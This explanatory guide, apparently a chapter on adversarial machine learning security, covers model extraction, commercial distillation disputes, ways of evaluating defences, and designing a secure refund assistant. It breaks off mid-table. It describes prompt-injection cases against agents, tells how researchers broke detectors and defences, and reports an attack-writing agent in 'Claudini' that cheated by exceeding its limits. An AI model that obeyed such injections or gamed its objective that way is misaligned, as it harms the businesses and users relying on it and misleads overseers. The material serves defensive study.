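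$$\ln\frac{p}{1-p} = w \cdot x + b.$$

The first query is an all-black image, in which every input is zero, so the answer gives $b$. Each of the next 3,072 queries sets one input to 1 and leaves the rest at zero. The answer to query $i$ gives $w_i + b$, and the attacker subtracts $b$ to get the weight $w_i$. After 3,073 queries the attacker has an exact copy. For example, if $b$ is 0 and the first weight is 0.01, the black image returns 0.5 and the next image returns 0.5025. The attacker recovers the weight by computing $\ln(0.5025/0.4975)$, which is 0.01. At the $2.40 per 1,000 queries that one commercial image filter charged, the copy would cost about $7.

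If the service rounded its probabilities to two decimals, both queries would return 0.50 and the attacker would learn almost nothing from them. The attacker would have to either change many inputs at once and settle for an approximate copy, or send more queries.

A deep network's many nonlinear layers rule out such a simple calculation, but a language model's last layer is linear. It multiplies an internal vector of perhaps 1,024 numbers by a large matrix to produce a logit for each of some 50,000 tokens. If an attacker collects a few thousand of these lists of logits, only 1,024 will be linearly independent, which reveals the width of the model's internal vectors. The lists also reveal the matrix, up to a change of coordinates.

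In 2024 a team including Nicholas Carlini and Florian Tramèr recovered the last layer of two small OpenAI models, ada and babbage, by querying them, for under $20. They found that the models had widths of 1,024 and 2,048. They also found the width of GPT-3.5 Turbo and estimated that recovering its last layer would cost under $2,000. The attack recovers only that one layer, which can't generate text on its own. OpenAI and Google changed their interfaces in response.

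### Distillation of commercial models

Copying a model's behaviour doesn't require access to its parameters. In distillation, a developer trains a "student" model on the answers of a stronger "teacher". Companies routinely do this with their own models to make smaller, cheaper versions. The current dispute is about competitors distilling a commercial model without permission.

Even a small amount of a model's output can be useful for training another model. NDTV's *China Taps US AI Models To Train Homegrown Rivals*, a Reuters report from November 2026, describes a 2024 project at Shanghai Jiao Tong University. Researchers selected about 5,000 answers from OpenAI's o1, translated them with another OpenAI model, and built 10,750 examples to further train Alibaba's Qwen2.5-72B. The report says distillation can't reproduce all of a leading model's abilities or remove the need for computing power.

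Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (February 2026) accused three Chinese companies of doing this on a much larger scale. It reported more than 16 million exchanges with Claude through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts, with over 13 million from MiniMax, over 3.4 million from Moonshot and over 150,000 from DeepSeek. Anthropic linked the traffic to the companies through IP addresses, request metadata and, in some cases, information from other firms. It warned that the copies would probably lack Claude's safeguards against misuse.

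In September, NSA, CISA and FBI's *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns Against U.S. AI Companies* (2026) added Alibaba, StepFun and Z.AI to the list. The agencies accused the six companies of extracting billions of tokens from Claude, GPT, Gemini and Grok models since late 2024, probably with the Chinese government's knowledge. They called distillation the core of the companies' development strategy and described DeepSeek's published training cost of $5.6 million as misleading because it left out the cost of this data.

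China's commerce ministry rejected the accusations as groundless. In Xinhua's *China firmly opposes U.S. groundless allegations on Chinese AI firms* (2026), a spokesperson called distillation a common and neutral technique, said US companies had disclosed distilling Chinese models, and threatened countermeasures if Washington acted against Chinese firms. According to a US official quoted by Reuters, Chinese officials had said in private talks in July that they were open to acting against intellectual-property theft, but they made no commitments.

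Some Chinese developers describe in their own papers how they train on the output of American models. Sources disagree about how much this explains their progress. A US official told Reuters that Washington considers it the main reason Chinese models have narrowed the gap, while two people familiar with Chinese developers called it one factor among several, alongside engineering, algorithms, data and model design.

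The agencies infer the importance of distillation from the scale and sophistication of the campaigns. This is weak evidence, because a token count doesn't show how much worse a model would have been without those tokens. Some of the advisory's details are also inconsistent. It lists GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 among the models DeepSeek distilled between late 2024 and mid-2025 to train R1 and V3. But GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 came out after mid-2025, and R1 was released at the start of that year.

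### Rate limits, altered answers and terms of service

Rate limits do little to stop an attacker with enough accounts from copying a model. The campaigns Anthropic described averaged fewer than 700 exchanges per account, a number a busy programmer could send. One reseller ran more than 20,000 fraudulent accounts at once and mixed the copying queries with ordinary customers' requests. When Anthropic banned an account, another replaced it.

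Providers therefore look for patterns across accounts. Help Net Security's *Chinese AI firms are siphoning capabilities from American models, CISA warns* (2026) lists some signs from the US advisory, such as round-the-clock use and new subscriptions that reach maximum usage almost immediately, though an automated business process could look much the same.

The agencies also recommend giving suspected copiers worse training material without telling them, by varying the style of answers, limiting the depth of reasoning or switching them to a weaker model. A wrongly suspected customer would then pay for worse answers without knowing it. The agencies report that the companies copying models check the quality of the answers they collect to detect such measures.

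The last barrier is the terms of service, and both OpenAI and Anthropic restrict the use of their models' output to train competing systems. But distillation itself isn't illegal, and a contract is hard to enforce against a foreign company that buys access through resellers under false names. China's commerce ministry also disputes the terms themselves, accusing some US companies of abusing their market position with unfair conditions, including broad geographic restrictions (Global Times, *China rejects US claim of AI distillation*).

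American companies have ignored such terms too. Engadget's *US authorities accuse Chinese AI companies of industrial-scale campaigns* reports that, according to OpenAI, Elon Musk admitted under cross-examination that xAI had trained models on OpenAI's output. By the time a provider can prove a breach, a model may already have been trained on the copied answers, and closing the account won't undo that.

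## How do you tell whether a defence works?

Many of the defences described so far, including defensive distillation, Blacklight and diffusion purification, looked strong when their developers tested them but failed when others tested them. When an attack fails, either the model has no adversarial example within the budget or the attack was too weak to find one. Judging a defence mostly means ruling out the second explanation.

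### Gradient masking

*Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* (Athalye, Carlini and Wagner, 2018) examined nine defences from that year's ICLR, a leading machine learning conference. The developers had argued that these defences resisted white-box attackers, but had not proved it. Athalye and colleagues broke six of them completely and one partly. The two that held up were Mądry and colleagues' adversarial training and a close variant of it.

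All seven broken defences relied on gradient masking, which makes gradients useless to an attacker but doesn't remove the adversarial examples. A defence may include a step that has no usable gradient, such as rounding. It may add randomness, so that the gradient from one run is a poor guide to the next. Or it may pass the input through such a long chain of computation that the gradients shrink to nothing or grow out of control. An attacker who searches in some other way can still find the adversarial examples.

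Athalye and colleagues list five results that should make a reader suspect masking:

- A one-step attack such as FGSM succeeds more often than an attack with many steps, such as PGD.
- A black-box attack succeeds more often than a white-box attack, although a white-box attacker can do everything a black-box attacker can.
- An attack with no limit on the size of the change still fails on some images. Such an attacker could simply replace the cat with a dog.
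- Random sampling within the budget finds adversarial examples that the gradient attack missed.
- A much larger budget does not raise the attack success rate.

A defence can show none of these signs and still mask gradients. *Gradient Obfuscation Checklist Test Gives a False Sense of Security* (Popovic, Paudel and colleagues, 2022) studied defences that add random noise inside the network. It found that other researchers had begun to treat the five signs as a conclusive test, although the list misses some cases.

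### Getting past a step that has no slope

Suppose a defence rounds every pixel value to the nearest multiple of 32 before the classifier receives the image. Brightness values of 110 and 111 both become 96, so the slope of the rounding step is zero there. The backward pass multiplies the slopes of successive steps, so this zero makes the whole gradient zero and PGD never moves. But 113 rounds to 128. An attacker who may change each pixel by up to 8 levels can therefore raise 110 by 3 and change the classifier's input by 32, if they know that brightening the pixel helps the attack.

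Athalye and colleagues get this direction with a method called backward pass differentiable approximation (BPDA). The attacker runs the real defence forwards, with the rounding, so that the loss is correct. On the backward pass they treat the rounding as if it had left the image alone. If $g$ is the rounding step and $f$ is the loss computed from the rounded image, the approximation is

$$\nabla_x f(g(x)) \approx \nabla_z f(z)\big|_{z=g(x)}.$$

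Each step is slightly wrong, but over many steps the errors matter little. Using the approximation on the forward pass as well works much worse, because the attacker is then attacking a different model.

If the step changes the input more drastically, the attacker needs a smooth approximation of it. One of the nine defences, thermometer encoding, turned each brightness value into a row of ones and zeros, so that 0.66 became 1111110000. Athalye and colleagues replaced each sharp switch from 0 to 1 with a gradual ramp on the backward pass. Its developers had reported 50 percent accuracy on CIFAR-10 with a budget of 0.031, and 80 percent when they added adversarial training. This attack, BPDA, cut these figures to 0 and 30 percent.

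Adversarial training without the encoding kept 47 percent accuracy, so the encoding had made the model less robust. The developers had trained against an attack that the masking had weakened. Their own results contained a warning, because adversarial examples transferred from another network cut accuracy to 67 percent, while their white-box attack, which should have been at least as strong, left it at 80 percent.

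To attack a randomised defence, the attacker averages the gradient over many random draws, just as they would average over camera angles when attacking with a printed object. One of the nine defences resized and padded each image at random. Its developers had dismissed an attack over all the random choices as "computationally impossible". Averaging reduced the network's accuracy from 32.8 percent to zero.

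### Adaptive tests that were too weak

By 2020 nearly all developers of new defences tested them with adaptive attacks, compared with almost none in 2017. But in *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses*, Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues (2020) attacked thirteen defences from leading conferences and substantially lowered the accuracy of each, using only known techniques. Many developers had reused an attack designed for an earlier defence without adapting it to their own.

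One defence, k-Winners-Take-All, kept only the largest values in each layer of the network and set the rest to zero. A tiny change to the input alters which values survive, so the loss jumps, and its gradient at any point is a poor guide to what happens nearby. The developers reported that an adversarially trained version had 50.0 percent accuracy at 8/255 after attacks with 20 to 40 steps. Tramèr and colleagues averaged the gradient at each step over 20,000 randomly altered copies of the image, which smoothed out the jumps and reduced accuracy to 0.16 percent.

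Another defence tried to detect adversarial examples by adding noise to the input and checking whether the logits shifted more than usual. Its developers reported that it caught 71.4 percent of them. Tramèr and colleagues altered each image until its logits matched those of an ordinary image from another class, so that the detector would measure nothing unusual. When they also averaged over the noise, the attack always fooled the classifier and the detector caught none of the altered images.

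Some defences took little effort to break. One classifier relied on so much randomness that it mislabelled unaltered images 5 to 10 percent of the time, so an attacker could resend an image until that happened. Another defence computed the logarithm of an exponential. This gives back the original number, but with rounding errors that ruined the gradient, and deleting the step was enough to break the defence.

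Tramèr and colleagues concluded that nobody could automate adaptive attacks, because no single strategy would have beaten all thirteen defences.

### AutoAttack

Experts don't have time to test every new defence themselves, so researchers also need a standard test. *Reliable Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness with an Ensemble of Diverse Parameter-free Attacks* (Croce and Hein, 2020) introduced AutoAttack, the set of four attacks behind the RobustBench leaderboard. AutoAttack is mainly meant to remove choices that a tester could get wrong.

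One such choice is PGD's step size. Croce and Hein's version starts with a step size of twice the perturbation budget. When progress stalls, it halves the step size and continues from the best point found so far.

The loss function is another. If a developer multiplies all of a network's logits by 1,000, its answers stay the same, but the slopes of the usual loss round to zero, as they did with defensive distillation. Croce and Hein added a loss that is unaffected by such scaling:

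$$-\frac{z_y - \max_{i\neq y} z_i}{z_{(1)} - z_{(3)}}.$$

Here $z_y$ is the logit of the correct class, and $z_{(1)}$ and $z_{(3)}$ are the largest and third-largest logits. Multiplying every logit by 1,000 multiplies the numerator and denominator by the same factor, so the loss does not change.

AutoAttack runs PGD with both losses, along with a minimum-norm attack and the Square Attack, which needs no gradients and so can succeed where gradient masking defeats the others. An image should count as robust only if the model classifies it correctly under every attack. If one attack fools the model on half the images and another fools it on the other half, accuracy is 50 percent under each attack, but the model's robust accuracy is zero.

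Croce and Hein tested more than 50 models from 35 papers with AutoAttack. It gave a lower robust accuracy than the papers had reported for all but two models, and for 13 the drop was more than 10 percentage points. They proposed AutoAttack as a minimal test for any new defence, but it is easily mistaken for a sufficient one. *Automated Discovery of Adaptive Attacks on Adversarial Defenses* (2021) presents a tool that builds a separate attack for each defence from known components. On 10 of 24 defences, it found between 3.0 and 50.8 percent more adversarial examples than AutoAttack. More recently, MeanSparse did well under AutoAttack but worse under an attack designed for it.

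AutoAttack also doesn't show how far its result is from the worst case, as Scionis and colleagues point out. When they moved away from the leaderboard's standard budget, all ten of their ImageNet models changed rank by at least two places.

### "The Attacker Moves Second"

Evaluation got worse when researchers turned to language models. Most developers tested their defences on fixed lists of old jailbreaks and injections, or ran a general-purpose attack with a small budget. In October 2025, Nasr, Carlini and colleagues broke twelve such defences in *The Attacker Moves Second*. The developers of most of these defences had reported attack success rates near zero.

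The researchers used four kinds of attacker. Each proposes an attack, scores the result, keeps what worked and tries again. The gradient-based attacker searched for token swaps and was the least reliable, so they used it on only one defence. The reinforcement learning attacker was a language model that used the defended system's replies to revise its attack over five rounds, and its weights were updated based on what worked. The search attacker kept a pool of earlier attempts and used Gemini 2.5 Pro to write variations on them, with up to 800 queries per scenario. The human attackers were more than 500 people in an online competition with $20,000 in prizes, who could watch the agent's actions in response to their text.

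The defences fell into four groups, and one group had three defences that relied on prompts. Spotlighting marks untrusted text, and sandwiching repeats the user's request. These two had let through as few as 1 percent of the fixed attacks, but the search attack succeeded on more than 95 percent of test cases. RPO adds an optimised passage to the prompt to prevent harmful answers, and the reinforcement learning attack succeeded against it 98 percent of the time.

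Three other defences trained the model on known attacks. Attacks on Circuit Breakers and StruQ succeeded 100 percent of the time. The success rate against Meta SecAlign, a model trained to ignore prompt injections, was 2 percent with fixed attacks and 96 percent with the search attack.

Four were detectors that screen text for injections, and the search attack succeeded against them in 71 to 94 percent of cases. The last two, DataSentinel and MELON, depend on a check that the attacker does not know about. Against DataSentinel, the attack redefined the user's task instead of replacing it, which the check did not detect. Against MELON, the search succeeded 76 percent of the time without information about how the defence worked and 95 percent with it.

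The table gives more detail on seven of the eight defences that Nasr and colleagues tested with the search attack on AgentDojo, a benchmark of office-style tasks. It leaves out Meta SecAlign, a separately trained model that a developer can't add to Gemini or GPT-5 Mini. The attack columns show the share of test cases in which an attack worked.

| Defence | Fixed attack, Gemini 2.5 Pro (%) | Search attack, Gemini 2.5 Pro (%) | Search attack, GPT-5 Mini (%) | Ordinary tasks completed, Gemini 2.5 Pro (%) |
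|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 30 | 100 | 75 | 74 |
| Spotlighting | 28 | 99 | 47 | 75 |
| Sandwiching | 21 | 95 | 69 | 73 |
| Protect AI detector | 15 | 90 | 81 | 39 |
| PIGuard detector | 0 | 71 | 49 | 39 |
| PromptGuard detector | 26 | 94 | 75 | 72 |
| Model Armor detector | 28 | 90 | 56 | 59 |
| MELON | 0 | 89 | 71 | 58 |

The fixed attack never worked on GPT-5 Mini, even with no defence, but the search attack succeeded in 75 percent of cases. A developer who had run only the fixed attack would have thought the model immune. PIGuard looks like the best of the detectors, but the Gemini agent completed barely half as many ordinary tasks with it as without it.

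The GPT-5 Mini results also complicate the paper's conclusion, because Spotlighting reduced the search attack's success rate from 75 to 47 percent and PIGuard reduced it to 49 percent. Nasr and colleagues believe a larger budget would overcome these defences too, but they did not test this.

At least one participant succeeded on each of the 29 scenarios that both people and the search attempted, while the search succeeded on 69 percent. This comparison favours people, because hundreds of participants may have tried a scenario that the search attempted only once. Of the three people who attempted all 29 scenarios, the best succeeded on 75 percent, and the search beat the other two.

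### Lessons and limits

Nasr and colleagues draw four lessons from these results. Small, fixed test sets are misleading because developers often build a defence using the same kinds of attack, while real attackers will use others. Automated attacks are worth running, but surviving them does not show that a defence is robust. People still find weaknesses that automated attacks miss, so developers should give skilled testers full details of the defence and make it easy for them to attack. Automatic graders, the models that decide whether an attack succeeded, are unreliable.

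The study has limits. Nasr and colleagues attacked each defence separately. They say that combining several detectors did not stop their attacks either, but give no figures. They assumed an attacker with abundant computing power because they wanted to know whether each defence could be broken, rather than how much computing that would take. In some tests the attacker also received the detector's confidence score, which a real product need not reveal. They left out designs such as CaMeL, which fix an agent's steps before it reads untrusted text, because their attack would be certain to fail in most of the chosen scenarios. The results are therefore no evidence against those designs, though Nasr and colleagues note that such designs suit fewer tasks.

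### Does it help to make attacks more expensive?

Researchers who break defences tend to ignore how much time and computing an attack takes. Athalye and colleagues argue that if an attack takes one second on one network and ten seconds on another, the second network is no more robust. Nasr and colleagues similarly argue that a language model defence that can be broken with a day's computing on ordinary hardware does not offer the kind of security that cryptography does.

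But few attackers of a commercial product have unlimited time, and some give up. Nasr and colleagues accept that detectors are useful against unsophisticated attackers. In their competition, the MELON detector cut the share of successful submissions against one version of Gemini from 11.1 to 0.4 percent. Somebody still got through, but success took much more effort, and the delay gives the defender time to notice the attack.

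*AutoDojo* (Ma, Li and colleagues, 2026) tested ten defences against a more realistic attacker that needs fewer resources. A language model writes an injection, is given only its success rate, and revises it a small number of times. It is not told which defence is in place. PIGuard blocked every fixed attack on a GPT-4o mini agent but let through 28 percent of the revised ones. The revised attacks regained some success against four of the five defences that had nearly stopped the fixed ones. The exception was Progent, which restricts an agent's tool calls. Attacks also worked much better when the user left the action open, for example by asking the agent to do whatever a message said.

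Whether making attacks harder protects anyone depends on how often attackers must repeat the work. A universal jailbreak may take months to find, but anyone can then reuse it. An attacker who needs a new injection for each company, and who may lose an account with every failure, has to repeat the effort for each target. Developers who claim to have made attacks harder should therefore measure how much effort the easiest known method takes and test whether an attack that succeeds on one target also works on others.

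### Harmful answers are hard to define and score

An attacker on an image classifier must make the label wrong while changing each pixel value by at most 8/255. Rando and colleagues argue that attacks on language models have no such exact goal or limit. Developers want to prevent "harmful" answers, which people define differently, and an attacker can write any text. It also isn't clear what counts as an attack. If a user asks a model to repeat a harmful passage they supplied, the model produces harmful text, but the user gains nothing.

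Without an exact goal, researchers cannot calculate the strongest attack or prove that no attack exists. They also struggle to repeat each other's work, because companies update commercial models without announcing it. Rando and colleagues recommend that researchers say whether a paper aims to demonstrate a real security problem or to improve scientific understanding. They think a loose definition of harm may be good enough for a demonstration, but scientific understanding requires a smaller, precisely defined problem. They acknowledge the opposing view that real security problems are messy and that safeguards which usually work may be sufficient.

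Most researchers now use a language model to grade answers, and Rando and colleagues identify three problems with this. First, these graders are less accurate than people, and many count any reply that isn't a refusal as a successful attack, even when it contains nothing harmful. Second, an attack may fool the grader as well as the model, so that a harmful answer is scored as harmless. Third, a defence may resemble its grader. If a developer used the same model to filter answers and to grade them, the defence would get a perfect score, because the filter would already have removed every answer the grader would mark as harmful.

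Attackers also learn to exploit the scoring. Nasr and colleagues rewarded their reinforcement learning attacker when a model protected by StruQ became more likely to output a chosen phrase. The attacker learned to repeat the phrase many times, which raised its score whether or not the defence worked, because language models tend to continue repetition. Nasr and colleagues therefore checked their successful attacks by hand. The participants in Anthropic's bounty who padded their answers with expected terms exploited the scoring in a similar way.

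### Attacks written by AI agents

Tramèr and colleagues' conclusion that nobody can automate adaptive attacks is now partly out of date. One of the earlier attempts, *AutoAdvExBench* (Carlini, Rando and colleagues, 2025), had AI agents attack published defences against adversarial examples. The agent that did best on exercise-style versions of the defences broke 75 percent of those but only 13 percent of the real ones. An agent with a stronger model broke 21 percent of the real ones.

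*Claudini* (2026) instead gave agents the task of inventing better attack algorithms. An agent running Claude Opus 4.6 started with 33 published methods for finding adversarial suffixes, along with their results. It repeatedly wrote a new method, ran it and used the result to plan the next. One target was gpt-oss-safeguard-20b, an OpenAI model with public weights that judges whether messages are safe. On 40 harmful requests that the agent had not seen, the best published method got past the model 47.5 percent of the time, compared with 80 percent for the agent's best method.

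Other methods from the agents then succeeded on all 50 test cases against the largest version of Meta SecAlign, compared with 82 percent for the best published method after tuning. The agents had developed these methods on unrelated models, not for this defence, so they were stronger general attacks rather than adaptive ones.

Most of the improvement came from combining and tuning known ideas. Once one agent had run out of legitimate improvements, it began to cheat by lengthening the suffix beyond the permitted limit and searching for lucky random starting points. This improved its score on the training example but not on the held-out ones. That is a good reason to keep some test cases away from any automated attacker.

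*Claudini* proposes attacks of this kind as the minimum test for any new defence. They need the model's weights, so an outsider can't run them against a closed product, but its developer can.

Developers of defences have started to use language models in their own tests. *APEX* (2026), which proposes a defence for AI agents, used GPT-5.4 to write a separate attack against each defence in its comparison. For one group of attacks, GPT-5.4 had only four rounds, with one candidate in each. In Nasr and colleagues' tests, the search typically needed between 13 and 110 queries before its first success, depending on the model and defence, so four candidates are probably too few to show much about how strong a defence is.

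### How many attempts are enough

A test with no successful attacks does not show that the success rate is zero. If each attempt succeeds with probability $p$, the chance of seeing no successes in $n$ independent attempts is $(1-p)^n$. For $p$ = 1 percent and $n$ = 300, this is

$$0.99^{300} \approx 0.05.$$

A defence that fails once in every hundred attempts would still get through a test of 300 attempts without a failure about one time in twenty. As a rule of thumb, if no attack succeeds in $n$ attempts, the 95 percent upper confidence bound on the success rate is about $3/n$. To support a rate below 1 in 10,000, a tester needs about 30,000 attempts without a success.

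A defence that lets through 1 percent of attacks offers little protection against a persistent attacker. The chance of at least one success is 63 percent in 100 independent attempts and 95 percent in 300, the number the tester made.

*Proof-of-Execution Memory* (2026) shows what to look for in a credible result. It studies attackers who plant false notes in an AI agent's memory that the agent has already completed a safety check. A language model that knew which phrases an existing filter looks for beat that filter in at least 295 of 300 trials against GPT-4o. The paper's new defence had no failures in 300 trials, which gives an upper limit of 1.3 percent on its failure rate, using a slightly more cautious formula than the rule of thumb.

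The upper limit on the success rate may be too low, because the 300 trials were 20 repetitions each of five kinds of attack in three situations. If the repetitions mostly turn out alike, there are closer to 15 independent trials than 300, and zero successes in 15 trials is consistent with a success rate of up to 18 percent. The attacking model was also adapting to the old filter, so the result is weak evidence of how the new defence would fare against an attacker who has studied it.

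Averages can also hide differences between scenarios. An average attack success rate of 1 percent could mean that every scenario fails once in a hundred attempts, or that one scenario in a hundred fails every time. Repeated attempts help the attacker in the first case but not in the second, where the attacker has to find the weak scenario. Best-of-N results suggest that real systems fall between these two cases. A tester should therefore report how many scenarios failed and how many attempts each one received.

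Detecting small differences between defences also requires large tests. To distinguish reliably between attack success rates of 1 and 2 percent, a tester needs roughly 2,300 attempts on each defence.

### A checklist for robustness claims

- Does the claim state the attacker's goal, knowledge, permitted changes and number of attempts? "90 percent accuracy within an $L_\infty$ budget of 0.031 against a white-box attacker" is specific enough for someone to disprove.
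- Did anyone design an attack for this particular defence, and run it after the developers had made their last change?
- Did the attack cover the whole system, including filters and any processing of the input, or only the model?
- Did the testers keep going until more steps or queries stopped helping?
- For a defence that an attacker can approach through gradients, do the results show any sign of masking? An attack with no limit on the change should always succeed.
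- Did skilled people try to break it, and were any of them independent of the developers?
- How well does the same model do with no defence, and how much accuracy or usefulness does the defence cost?
- Is the success rate a share of attempts or of targets, and how wide is the uncertainty?
- Who or what decided which attacks had succeeded, and did a person check a sample? The grader should not resemble the defence's own filter.
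- If there is a certificate, does its budget cover the changes a real attacker would make? If there isn't, the robustness figure is the best result of the attacks tried so far, and a better attack can only lower it.

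## How would you defend a particular product, and how would you explain it?

An interviewer might ask how to protect an assistant that reads customers' email, searches company records and can issue refunds. The candidate should give a reason for each choice and explain what would be lost with a simpler one. The question is realistic, since *When AI Agents Take Actions* (Willing, 2026) reports that companies are connecting support assistants directly to the systems that issue refunds.

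The candidate should start by stating assumptions, so that the interviewer can correct them. Suppose the company is a very large online marketplace, and the assistant handles 10 million exchanges a day. About 120,000 of them end in a refund, which averages $20, so refunds come to $2.4 million a day. (The company and its figures are invented.)

The assistant may not need to issue refunds at all. *Careful adoption of agentic AI services* (2026), written by the Australian Signals Directorate with five other security agencies from the US, UK, Canada and New Zealand, advises organisations to use AI agents only for low-risk, non-sensitive tasks. Refunds involve money and personal data, so they arguably don't qualify. The simplest safe design has an employee approve every refund. At one minute each, that takes 2,000 hours a day, or 250 full-time employees, who would soon approve refunds without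 reading them. If the company wants to automate small refunds, the rest of the design has to make them low-risk.

### Assets

The company can lose customer data as well as refund money. SC Media's *Sloppy AI defenses take cybersecurity back to the 1990s, researchers say* describes a test in which a researcher named Sharbat emailed a customer-service agent and got it to send him the contents of a customer database. The agent ran on Microsoft's Copilot Studio and was modeled on a real one at the consultancy McKinsey. According to *Pwn the Enterprise*, the researchers' own account, they found more than 3,500 Copilot Studio agents on the internet. The attack they used no longer works.

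The assistant can also make promises. Air Canada argued that its chatbot was a separate legal entity responsible for what it told a customer, but a tribunal held the airline responsible, as *The Bot Gave Away the Store* explains. A candidate who lists only refunds as an asset would leave the database exposed and might let the assistant make promises that the company has to keep.

### Attackers and their access

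The most likely attacker is a customer who wants a refund they aren't owed. Strangers can also email the assistant, from as many addresses as they like. Both can see the assistant's replies and whether money arrives, but neither can see inside the model.

Outsiders can reach the assistant without emailing it, because company records contain text they wrote, such as delivery notes and product reviews. Vissers and Van hamme (2026), in *How we helped Bunq secure their financial AI assistant*, describe a test at a digital bank. They sent a customer €0.02 with instructions for the assistant in the transfer's description. When the customer asked about recent transactions, the assistant read the description and could pass on a convincing phishing message. Their company sells protection against such attacks, so it has an interest in stressing the danger, but the attacker needed only a bank account.

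An attacker might also take over a connected tool. The Australian guidance describes a hypothetical support agent with a third-party scheduling component that nobody reviewed properly. The agent checks permissions only once, at start-up, so an attacker who compromises the component can then reach billing and refunds.

Treating company records as trusted would simplify the system, but it would also let anyone who can write a product review give the assistant instructions.

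### Trust boundaries

A trust boundary is a point where data or requests pass from a less trusted part of a system to a more trusted one. Here, emails and records cross one when they enter the model, and the model's tool calls cross another when they reach the company's systems. Replies, which may contain private data, cross a boundary in the other direction when they leave the company. Many products check only the model's input and what it writes to the user. Sharbat complained that "there's no filter between the LLM and its tools."

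The tools also need to be given the identity of the person whose request they are carrying out. Beede's *Confused Deputies in Slack* reports a month-long red-team test of two workplace assistants, which acted with the broad permissions of their own service accounts instead of those of the person asking. If the marketplace's assistant worked this way, any email could cause it to access any customer's record.

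The lookup tool should therefore return only the records of the customer who is asking. Customers should have to log in before the assistant opens an order, because an attacker who knows a customer's email address could forge it as the sender's address and pose as that customer. Logging in adds a step for honest customers.

### The worst outcome of each attack

David C advises designers to assume that a successful injection lets the attacker use the assistant's tools directly. With that assumption, the candidate doesn't have to guess which wording might fool the model.

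| Attacker | Worst outcome if the tools have no limits | Control that limits it |
|---|---|---|
| Dishonest customer | Repeated refunds for goods that arrived safely | One refund per order, and a limit per customer |
| Stranger sending email | Payments to their own account, or a copy of the customer database | Refunds only to the original payment method, and lookups only for the logged-in customer |
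| Author of text in a record | Phishing messages or false promises under the company's name | Replies that contain no outside links and use fixed wording about refunds |
| Intruder in a connected tool | Altered records that make false refunds look genuine | A permission check on every call, and no power to edit records |

Attacks like the one in the last row have already happened. In November 2026 CERT-In, India's computer emergency agency, warned of attackers who had changed business records or approval relationships and then let legitimate systems make the payments. *AI-Assisted Cyberattacks Trigger Unauthorized Payments at Indian Banks and Fintech Firms* (The Hacker News, 2026) reports that these payments raised no alert. Similarly, refunding only orders marked "returned" won't protect the marketplace if the assistant can also mark orders as returned.

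Leaving out a limit on payments can be expensive. OECD's *AI Prompt Injection Exploit Drains Grok-Linked Crypto Wallet* (2026) describes an attacker who tricked two AI agents into transferring crypto tokens worth $150,000 to $200,000. A maximum transfer size, enforced by code outside the models, would have reduced the loss.

### Controls by layer

The most important control is to keep the model from deciding whether to pay. One model, with no tools, reads the email and fills in a form with an order number and one of ten fixed reasons for the request. Ordinary code compares the form with the company's records and decides. It pays only to the original payment method, once per order, and never more than $50 without an employee's approval. Hidden text in an email can make the model enter a false reason, but the form has no field for a new recipient. The design is similar to CaMeL but simpler,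 and its drawback is that customers whose problem doesn't fit the form have to wait for a person.

OpenAI's *Designing AI agents to resist prompt injection* (2026) usefully compares an AI assistant to human support staff. Shops expect customers to mislead their staff, so they limit the refunds staff can give. OpenAI recommends placing the same controls on the assistant as on a person in the same job. *ClawGuard* (2026) applies a similar principle to agents generally, by having code check every tool call against rules the user has confirmed. The paper reports robust protection on six injection benchmarks with no loss of usefulness.

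The company can also add a detector for incoming email, mark untrusted text, and check replies for other customers' data. These measures make successful attacks less frequent, but the candidate shouldn't multiply their failure rates together. If the detector misses 5 percent of attacks and the model follows 10 percent of the ones it receives, the combined rate is 0.5 percent only if the two fail independently. An attacker who keeps trying will look for an email that gets past both, and the $50 limit still applies if one does.

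OpenAI reports that filters like this detector don't usually catch well-developed attacks, because recognising one is much like recognising a lie. Using the detector alone would be cheaper to build, but there would be no limit on what each missed attack could cost.

The company also needs an hourly limit on total automatic refunds. Refunds average $100,000 an hour, so a limit of $150,000 would let an attack add about $50,000 in an average hour before automatic payments stop. The limit should vary with the time of day, because a fixed limit would let an attacker take much more at night, when there are fewer legitimate refunds. An attacker could also reach the limit to disrupt the service, so the system should send requests above it to staff instead of refusing them.

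None of these defenses catches a customer who lies convincingly about a broken parcel. Human staff have the same problem, and shops manage it by watching for customers who make claims too often.

### Test plan

The first tests should bypass the model. A tester sends tool calls directly, as an attacker in full control of the model would, and checks that the code refuses every forbidden one. Ordinary software tests work well because the code follows fixed rules.

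Next, skilled testers attack the whole assistant in a copy of the system with fake customers and fake money. They should know how the defences work and record how far each attack got. *Prompt Injection Detection for Email Agents Through Attack Chain Modeling* (2026) separates an attack into stages: the assistant retrieves the email, the email gets past the defence, the assistant calls a tool, it gives the tool the inputs the attacker needs, and the attacker achieves the goal. Suppose 300 test emails cause no harm, but the assistant never opened 200 of them. Only the other 100 tested the model, so the result supports a failure rate below about 3 percent, not 1 percent.

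Testers should try sequences as well as single actions because, as *APEX* notes, steps that are harmless separately can combine into an attack. For example, looking up an order and sending a receipt to a new address are both normal, but together they could give a stranger a customer's home address.

The test set also needs genuine emails that resemble attacks, such as one from a customer who wants a refund sent to a new card because the old one has expired. Without them, a filter that blocks everything would get a perfect score.

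A public benchmark would be quicker, but its attacks weren't written to test this company's rules. The Australian guidance warns that current evaluations of agents can be sensitive to small changes in wording and only partly reflect real use. It recommends increasing an agent's independence gradually. The marketplace could start with staff approving every refund for a small group of customers, then automate refunds under $10, and raise the limit only if losses stay low.

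### Monitoring and false alarms

The company should log every tool call somewhere the assistant can't write. It should watch failed calls especially closely because, as David C points out, an attacker will probably have to refine an attack before it works. A separate system should also compare each day's refunds with the parcels that came back. The Indian attackers exploited weak checks of this kind.

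A classifier can flag suspicious exchanges, but most of its flags will be wrong if attacks are rare. Suppose 100 of the 10 million daily exchanges are attacks. The classifier catches 95 percent of attacks and flags 0.05 percent of legitimate exchanges, the share of production queries that Cunningham and colleagues reported for Anthropic's weapons safeguards. It then raises

$$0.95 \times 100 + 0.0005 \times 9{,}999{,}900 \approx 95 + 5{,}000 = 5{,}095$$

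flags a day, and only $95/5{,}095$, or 1.9 percent, are real attacks. A classifier that caught every attack would barely change this, because it would add only five real flags. The false alarms come from the huge number of legitimate exchanges, so the only way to improve the figure much is to reduce them.

A second stage can do that by examining only the flagged exchanges. It might be a larger model that also looks at the customer's order history. Suppose it forwards 2 percent of the false flags and 90 percent of the real ones.

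| | Real attacks | False alarms | Share of flags that are real |
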